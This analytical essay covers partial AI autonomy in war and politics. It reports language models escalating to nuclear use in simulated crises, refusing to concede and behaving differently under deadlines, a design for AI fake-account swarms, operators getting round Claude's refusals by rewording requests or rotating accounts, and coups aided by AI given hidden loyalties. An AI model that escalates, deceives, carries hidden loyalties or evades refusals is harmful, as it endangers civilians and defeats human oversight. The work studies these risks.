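Rivals can easily copy military AI that grows out of commercial products, but not AI that armed forces develop for purely military uses. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that the effect on the balance of power depends largely on which kind matters more in war. If commercial AI matters more, companies seeking profit will spread it around the world, as they did with railways. Many countries can then compete, and since none keeps a lead in quality for long, they may compete on quantity. If purely military AI matters more, catching up takes espionage or years of research, as it did with stealth aircraft. Early adopters then keep their lead, and power stays with countries such as the United States, China and Russia, though their ranking could change.

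Partial autonomy seems to be spreading some military capabilities widely while leaving others to a few states. Small Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules for drones, and Russia has built self-targeting drones around a civilian computer. But software that helps to run a whole campaign also needs satellites, secure networks and data about the enemy, which few states have. CNAS points out that data are less interchangeable than oil. A country with a huge store of mobile phone records can't use them to train software that recognises objects in satellite pictures.

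States also need more than the technology itself. Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory" holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. High costs favour rich countries, while the need to reorganise often hurts the leading power, because its senior officers built their careers on the old way of fighting. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

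By this reasoning, air forces should readily accept software that sorts drone video, because it threatens no influential group, but should be slower to accept aircraft that replace fighter pilots. Horowitz saw a possible warning in the US Navy's decision to buy a drone that refuels crewed jets instead of a stealthy armed drone that could have done some of the jets' work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole economies. Steckler cites Ding's work on the "innovation fallacy", the mistaken assumption that the country that invents a technology will gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use across industry. On this view, a country with the best AI laboratory could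 lose ground to one with more people who know how to apply AI.

Both theories fit their historical cases well, but they are hard to use for predicting who will win, because an armed force's ability to reorganise often cannot be seen until it has tried. Horowitz acknowledges this risk of circular reasoning in arguments about military culture.

### Cheap weapons and large factories

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that cheap drones help smaller forces more than larger ones. Ukraine, for example, spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small explosive boats that sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Operators steered most of those boats by remote control, so the attacks are better evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons help smaller forces than that autonomy does. Autonomy should help most where trained people are scarce. Horowitz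 and CNAS both expect it to benefit rich countries with small populations, such as Israel and Singapore, because they can afford to replace soldiers with machines.

In a long war, however, cheap weapons favour whoever can produce the most of them. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Chinese companies have over 80 percent of the global drone market, and Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts, so its defence against Russia relies partly on a country that also supplies Russia. The United States bars Chinese components from its weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones there "literally 100 times more expensive". That is one company's claim, but labour is also much cheaper in Ukraine, where a worker at one drone and electronics maker earns about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

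Large states can also copy the weapons of small ones. SpektreWorks, an American firm that may have as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone. It won a contract in the summer of 2025, and less than a year later American forces were flying its version in combat during the war with Iran.

Cheap autonomy seems to help a weak state inflict losses on an attacker more than it helps it win a long war. Scharre notes that drones have helped freeze the front line in Ukraine, because each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault. That helps whichever side is defending, including Russia where it holds Ukrainian land.

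### Five thousand targets a day

The American air campaign against Iran shows how little faster targeting can achieve by itself. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find and process possible targets. According to an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency cited by Steckler, targeting teams processed fewer than 100 targets a day before they had computer vision and 1,000 a day with it. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised the figure to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

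That is about 340 strikes a day. The old rate of under 100 targets a day might have held the campaign back, unless planners had prepared a long list beforehand, but 1,000 a day would have been plenty. The last fivefold increase therefore can't explain the number of strikes. By then the limit was probably the supply of aircraft and bombs, the time commanders took to approve attacks, or the number of targets worth hitting. A longer list may still have helped commanders choose better targets. It is unclear what the official counted as "processing" a target.

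Steckler concludes that the United States struggled to get favourable results from the bombing, and that the bombing did not change how America fights. He compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of success. The United States' large lead in this technology did not decide the war, though perhaps no bombing campaign could have achieved what Washington wanted from Iran.

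### What would a major war change?

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, describes eight barriers that slow the American military's adoption of AI. He uses autonomous drones as his main case and considers what would happen in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Drones have little training data for unfamiliar battlefields | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
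| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the drones at home | Resistance gives way after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Mostly falls |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
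| Industry | American drone makers lack alternatives to Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing parts and high labour costs remain |
| Testing | A robotic helicopter flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Much faster, though weapons must still meet a minimum standard |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain delayed an AI update because he was unsure of it in combat | Largely remains, since units need new training, supplies and tactics |
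| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Approvals speed up, but commanders keep authority over the use of force |

Ukraine's experience supports much of this forecast. Testing and approving an uncrewed system there used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still outperform the autonomous systems it can get. Haste can also make weapons unreliable. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

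If Steckler is right, war quickly removes the barriers posed by rules and attitudes, but not those posed by a lack of factories and training. A state that had built the factories and retrained its units in peacetime would start with a lead that its opponent could not quickly close, even if the opponent had better laboratories. Steckler doesn't want to remove every barrier, because he argues that careless delegation to machines would make the use of force more likely and that soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust.

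### Does cheap prediction make people more important?

Avi Goldfarb, who co-developed the O-ring model of automation, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a cheap way to make predictions, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. Military decisions also require data for the predictions and judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. As prediction gets cheaper, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, just as cheaper cars make roads more valuable.

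For example, software might put the chance that a building is an enemy headquarters at 90 percent. Bombing it is then worthwhile on average only if hitting a family home by mistake is less than nine times as bad as destroying a headquarters is good. A commander who thinks it is 20 times as bad needs to be more than 95 percent certain. More pictures of the building can change the probability, but they can't show how much weight to give a mistaken strike.

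Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in some routine administration and supply. They expect enemies to attack each other's data, and wars to bring a lot of confusion rather than quick victories by robots. Scharre gives a Cold War example of bad data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB rewarded agents for sending reports, so they sent worthless ones.

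One objection is that people don't have to exercise judgment separately for each target. A commander can decide once how certain the software must be, and the machine can apply that rule to 5,000 targets. Judgment is then still very important, but few people are needed to exercise it. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before language models could recommend a course of action and argue for it, which looks more like judgment than prediction, even if the advice is bad. And an armed force that cares little about hitting the wrong target can manage with poor data and little judgment, as Russia's use of self-targeting drones against Zaporizhzhia suggests.

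These objections show that armies may use fewer people or do without careful judgment, but they don't show that judgment has lost its value. The Iran campaign supports Goldfarb and Lindsay on that point. American forces could process far more targets than they struck, but they still needed judgment to work out how bombing would achieve their aims.

### Less time to notice a mistake

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five missiles. He had orders to report an attack, and his report could have led to retaliation. He decided that the system was faulty because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

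Petrov was wise to doubt the system because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in 1,000, an alarm is about ten times as likely to be real as false, but a country that automatically fired back in response to one would still have about a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Scharre adds that nobody can properly test how well an AI system would recognise a surprise nuclear attack, because there are no real examples to train it on.

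Speed also leaves less time to check targets in conventional war. Fifty analysts who each work ten hours a day can spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only six minutes on each of 5,000. The US military is formally investigating an airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler doesn't attribute that strike to AI, but it shows how many lives can depend on checking a target.

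Mistakes could spread faster when both sides use autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagine two hostile swarms operating close together during a crisis. Each has to react within seconds, so a glint of sunlight mistaken for a missile launch could start an exchange of fire. The makers could not have tested the two swarms together, because each side keeps its software secret. Altmann and Sauer, like Scharre, compare the danger to the stock market's flash crash, but war has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that pause trading.

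Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) separates the effects of speed from those of reduced human control. If leaders fear that a faster enemy could defeat them before they can respond, they have a reason to attack first. But commanders dislike weapons they can't control, so they may hesitate to deploy them. Secrecy makes both problems worse, since an enemy's algorithms are much harder to count than its ships.

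Fear of being too slow could start a war. Suppose a state values continued peace at 60, striking first at 50, both sides striking at once at 35, and being struck first at 20. It does best to wait unless it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival is about to strike. If faster weapons reduce the value of being struck first to 5, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Its rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other.

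AI may also make surprise attacks harder, because it can search satellite images for signs of preparation faster than people can. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States saw the preparations in satellite images and other intelligence, and warned its allies. Scharre thinks AI could make war more or less likely overall, depending on how states use it.

### When no pilot is at risk

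Leaders may send a drone on a mission they would consider too dangerous for a pilot, so drones can make clashes more common. But losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that human players in wargames also tended to respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

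The overall risk of war depends on how many clashes occur and how dangerous each one is. If crewed aircraft get into ten clashes, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war, the total chance of war is about 18 percent. Drones that get into 40 clashes, each with a 0.5 percent chance, produce the same total. The 2019 case and Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that each drone clash is less dangerous, but they don't show how many more clashes drones would get into.

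Deploying robots without soldiers can also weaken deterrence. A few thousand soldiers stationed in an allied country might not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it hard for their own government to stay out of the war. An attacker who only had to destroy robots might expect a milder response.

### Deciding the response in advance

A state can try to deter an attack by setting its weapons to retaliate automatically. An attacker might doubt that a president would risk nuclear war over a small ally, but would have less reason to doubt that a machine nobody could stop would retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because those systems reduce human control. The participants were responding to an imaginary crisis, and real leaders might react differently.

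A state can make a threat believable by letting a machine carry it out, but then nobody can choose a milder reply if the machine responds to a false alarm, or to a small clash that both governments would rather ignore. The threat also fails to deter an enemy who doesn't know about it or thinks it is a bluff. A software setting is harder for a rival to see than troops on a border, and the state can change it back in secret.

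*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research organisation. People played a future confrontation in East Asia involving China, the United States, Japan and the two Koreas, in which the opposing sides had advanced autonomous systems. As the conflict developed, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, partly to show resolve. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising when an opponent wants to back down.

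The RAND game shows how unintended escalation could happen, but not how likely it is, because it was one game and its designers had to guess how weapons that did not yet exist would behave. It is still useful evidence about human behavior, because the players treated greater autonomy as a signal even though it reduced their own control.

Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use them. Officials can still ask AI for advice under these commitments, which is one reason researchers have started to test what language models recommend in a crisis.

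### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Early tests found that language models often escalate. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, models ran invented countries that could trade, negotiate, arm or attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

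In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not.

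| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | How often it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne also reports this percentage for games in which the two sides threatened each other, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it for nuclear threats. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

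All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. The game gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating further, and the opponent never learned that this was an accident. At 10 percent each, ten such actions have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one accident.

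GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it usually held back and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline approaching, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear attack that its opponent had not predicted. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have been misleading about the model. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effects of the scenarios' other details.

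### Why simulated play may not predict what states do

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side took the more extreme action, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that conceded while its opponent stood firm would therefore lose territory, and because the models saw the results of earlier turns, they could have learned this. Their refusal to concede may reflect the scoring as much as the models' own tendencies. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model that acted recklessly in that role was partly following its instructions.

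A different game can produce a calmer result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. Earlier studies had led them to expect escalation. In the first version of their game, the two countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, it is a sweeping interpretation of Payne's study to say that AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation if armed forces adopt it.

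Small changes in a question can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move in a conflict where only their side had nuclear weapons, a launch would win the game, and the enemy could not retaliate. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference unlikely to affect a head of state's decision.

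Jensen and colleagues tested this kind of instability on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and most of these were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers to the same question matched only 43 percent of the time.

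These models are also poor stand-ins for governments, because they have no cities to lose, no allies to consult and no generals who might refuse an order. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, cautions that its results describe a model playing the role of a state, not the state itself. That study had no human players for comparison either. Payne acknowledges that his 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings, and the companies have since released newer models.

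The experiments are more informative about the advice officials might get from a model. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that two officials who asked the same model the same question could get different recommendations, and that each might assume the model would always give that answer. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, if someone had time to do it.

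## Does partial autonomy change political competition?

In domestic politics, parties and propagandists need many writers and canvassers to win support, and rulers need many soldiers and officials to carry out orders. Partial autonomy has clearly reduced the number of people needed to run a messaging campaign, but there is no good evidence that this has changed who wins elections. It could also let rulers govern with the cooperation of fewer people, which would be a bigger change.

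The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Experiments show that AI can out-argue people in text conversations. Records of real operations show that one person can run hundreds of fake accounts or build a surveillance system. The claims that AI will make coups easier or slowly deprive citizens of influence rest almost entirely on reasoning.

### How one person can run hundreds of accounts

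Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule. Platforms could spot them because independent people rarely post the same thing at the same moment, and answering real users convincingly took staff. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how language models could do that work. Their "malicious AI swarm" would operate roughly like this:

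1. A person sets the aim, such as making a policy look unpopular.
2. The software gives each account a lasting identity, with its own style and a memory of past conversations.
3. Each account writes its own posts and replies to real users, adapting to the slang and concerns of the group it has joined.
4. The system records which messages get a response, tries variations and passes the successful ones to other accounts.
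5. The accounts check in with a central program from time to time, so that their stories stay consistent.

The operator is on the loop because they can change the aim or shut the system down but don't approve each post. Schroeder and his co-authors worry most about a false appearance of agreement. People often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and fifty accounts with different voices look like fifty independent opinions.

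*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes four levels of automation. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct many accounts with distinct identities. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to how people react, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers consider speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

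They found no clear evidence that anyone is running fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, because local people can supply trusted accounts, political judgment and a command of the language. Models do worse in many African languages than in English, which makes fake accounts less convincing but also weakens the software that platforms use to detect them.

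The best records of real operations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of the influence operations.

| Operation | Who ran it | What they produced with AI | Real audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites for six continents | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, promoted by more than 300 fake accounts | Little visible engagement |
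| Election manipulation in Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Software to manage about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters in all 222 constituencies | No evidence that it spread to real communities |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | No evidence of a wider audience |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Material for about 300 fake accounts, and speeches for a UN meeting | Unconfirmed |
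| Praise for a Kenyan minister | One person | Posts in batches of 50 | None found |

These cases are good evidence that small teams can now produce what once took a large staff. Most of the operations belong on the first two levels, since people chose the message and used AI to produce it in volume. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group went further. Its AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copied his style, and held live conversations with his contacts in Iran, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. A committee still approved the operation's work, so more than one person was involved in running it.

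Getting people to pay attention was much harder than producing the material. Anthropic found that most of it drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it reached the widest audience when state media carried it, including on radio in the Central African Republic. The sample may understate how well such operations can do, because Anthropic stopped some of them before they could build an audience and can't see operations that use other companies' models.

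Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on human operators, had a similar problem in 2016. One percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and his co-authors suggest that AI could make such operations cheaper and faster, but more posts won't help much if the same small group sees them.

### Can AI out-argue a champion debater?

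Language models are very persuasive once someone is willing to talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

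| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by about four points.

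AI seems to be more persuasive than the debaters because it supplies more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

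The AI in these experiments sent every message without anyone checking it. Reading a 294-word reply takes more than a minute, so a campaign that had a person check each one for accuracy would lose most of the speed. It might keep much of the persuasive power, since it could still send long messages, but the experiment restricted length and speed together, so its results don't separate their effects.

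The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect among participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore get the most from such conversations shortly before a vote, or would have to keep repeating them.

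### From conversations to votes

The participants in those experiments were paid to take part, whereas a real campaign has to persuade voters to start talking. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested conditions closer to a real campaign by running experiments around four votes, including the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Short conversations with AI changed people's preferences and voting intentions by more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect lasted over a month. But these participants had also agreed to talk, and the study measured their voting intentions rather than their actual votes.

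Few voters may respond to a campaign chatbot outside an experiment. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that in a 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to message more than a million voters. In just under three weeks, this led to more than 10,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred voters messaged. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and the group aimed it at voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

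If one in ten of those conversations had switched a vote from Taylor's opponent to her, the margin would have changed by about 2,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, but Taylor won by a large margin. The actual effect is unknown because her victory doesn't show how the same voters would have behaved without the messages.

The number of people a campaign reaches can matter as much as how persuasive it is. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research on the 2018 US midterm elections in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. Across a million people, that small effect would add 2,500 voters without anyone having to reply. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still follow little political news and that durably changing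 public opinion at scale will remain difficult. Their forecast fits the low engagement that Anthropic found.

Influence operations may also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Schroeder and his co-authors note that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. A survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* found that 84 percent of people in eight countries were worried about fake content made with AI, though it didn't show that fakes caused the worry. Conversations with AI might help to restore trust. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomized WhatsApp experiment with people who doubt electoral institutions, during Brazil's October 2026 elections.

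Automated persuasion passes the test for entry more clearly than the other three tests for a change in the rules. A lone operator in Bangladesh can now produce false news steadily, and a small charity could hold thousands of conversations with donors. It is less clear that a different resource has become scarce, because campaigns were already competing for attention.

If every campaign had equally good AI, much of its persuasive advantage would probably cancel out. The companies that supply the models could then gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both have equal access to them.

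### How many people does a ruler need?

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire and officials who will carry out decrees. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check.

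"AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. People who build such systems could give them a hidden loyalty that would remain after an army or a ministry started using them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or break into an opponent's computers. The paper is mainly about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, so today's partly autonomous machines are only a weak test of its argument.

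Partial autonomy could still reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. The table shows what happens to a fleet of 10,000 armed drones as each operator controls more of them. The last column assumes that the ruler can find only 500 operators who will obey any order.

| Drones per operator | Operators needed | Refusals that ground half the fleet | Drones that 500 loyal operators can fly |
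|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |

Partial autonomy helps a ruler by letting him be much more selective about who carries out his orders. If each operator controls fifty drones, 200 people can do what used to take 10,000. It is hard to find 10,000 people who will fire on a crowd, but 200 can come from one loyal unit, and the ruler can pay them well and watch them closely. If operators are just as likely to refuse as before, having fewer of them doesn't make an order easier to stop. Stopping half the force would take 100 refusals instead of 5,000, but that is still half the operators. Likewise, if 30 percent refuse, about 30 percent of the drones stay on the ground, however many each person controls.

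A smaller group can also keep a secret more easily. If each person who knows of a plot has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, a plot known to 200 people has about a 13 percent chance of staying secret, and one known to 10,000 has practically none.

No army is known to have reached close to fifty armed drones per operator in combat, and in Ukraine nearly every drone still needs its own pilot. The recorded cases of governments managing with fewer people come from surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports two cases that Anthropic uncovered. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities built a system that gathers data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on people. In China, an intelligence operation for religious affairs that had used "many teams of analysts" now produces thousands of investigations a month from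 a single office with an AI assistant.

Neither case shows how accurate the files were or what the authorities did with them. But surveillance and armed force could reinforce each other, because a ruler who knows more about his officers can better judge which 200 to trust.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work, taxes and military service. If machines took over more of the work and the fighting, governments would have less reason to serve them. People might still vote, but a government that no longer needed them would risk less by ignoring the result. Each step might seem sensible by itself, as when a ministry automates an office to save money.

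This argument depends on machines continuing to take over human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Nobody has observed the process from beginning to end, so the argument rests on reasoning, supported by the historical link between governments' need for people and the rights those governments granted.

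The argument is also weaker while autonomy is partial, because people who do an essential task can stop everything that depends on it. Suppose machines do 95 percent of a country's work, but 2,000 technicians keep the power grid running. The technicians could shut down most of the economy by going on strike, so the government would have to listen to them, even if it could largely ignore a strike by everyone else. Most citizens could therefore lose influence long before full autonomy, while a small group gained it. That group might defend everyone's rights, but it might also settle for higher pay for its own members.

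### When can the remaining people still refuse?

The same reasoning is the main reply to the fear of AI-enabled coups. A partly autonomous force still needs technicians to maintain it, companies to supply its software and parts, and people to approve its actions. There are fewer of these people than there were soldiers, so each refusal has more effect, and an operator who controls fifty drones can ground them all by walking away.

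Anthropic's records show, to a limited extent, what happens when a supplier refuses to help. The operator of the campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude balked at some of the Malaysian operator's requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and Iranian users used foreign phone numbers to get around a national block. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it found, but its refusals had mostly caused delay. Supplying a propagandist is also much easier than supplying an army, so these cases are weak evidence about whether a company could stop a coup.

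A refusal does little to stop a ruler who can easily replace whoever refuses. Someone banned by one AI company can try another, or run an openly available model that no company can switch off. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote political messages in the voices of different characters. A country that makes its own drones and trains its own models has less to fear from foreign suppliers. And if the head of an AI company is one of the plotters, which Davidson and his co-authors think is possible, the company won't refuse.

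The people who remain must also know what they are being asked to do, and their refusal must stop the machines. A technician who updates the drones' software for a "security exercise" may not learn the update's purpose until the drones are in the air. An approver provides no protection if the ruler can turn off the approval step, or if the system proceeds when the approver doesn't respond.

Finally, a refusal has to take effect in time. If drones can fly for two weeks without maintenance, technicians who refuse to service them could cut short a months-long crackdown but not a three-day coup.

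## Does competition push people out of the decision?

Competition pushes people out of a decision when waiting for their approval does more harm than the mistakes they would have caught. Armies and AI companies feel this pressure, but some have kept human control even when it slowed them down. That counts against the view that partial autonomy is unstable because whoever first lets a machine act without approval wins and everyone else has to follow.

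The argument that competition pushes people out of the decision applies only to steps where a person causes a delay or depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Removing a pilot who picks the target before a drone's final dive, for example, wouldn't make the dive any faster. There is also little pressure to remove people where partial automation is cheapest.

### A race that leaves both sides worse off

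Suppose two rival armies each have a person approve every attack. The faster army gains 10 points and the slower one loses 10. An army that removes approval becomes faster but has more accidents, which lose it 4 points on average. If both armies make the same choice, neither is faster. The table shows one army's score in this case and in a second case where the average loss from accidents is 12.

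| The army's choice | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | −10 |
| Remove approval, accidents cost 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Remove approval, accidents cost 12 | −2 | −12 |

An army gains by removing approval, whatever its rival does, if the harm from accidents is less than 10, the value of being faster. If the harm is 4, removing approval leaves an army better off by 6 whether or not its rival does the same. Both armies therefore remove it and end up at −4, although both would have had 0 if they had kept it. If the harm is 12, removing approval leaves an army worse off by 2, so it should keep approval even if its rival doesn't.

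It also matters whom the accidents harm. If accidents do 12 units of harm but 8 of those fall on civilians whom the army ignores, the army will act as if the harm were only 4. If the 8 fall on the rival instead, both armies still remove human approval, and each ends up at −12.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. If the teams know how skilled their rivals are, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If it took more, the team behind would cut its own precautions and overtake it.

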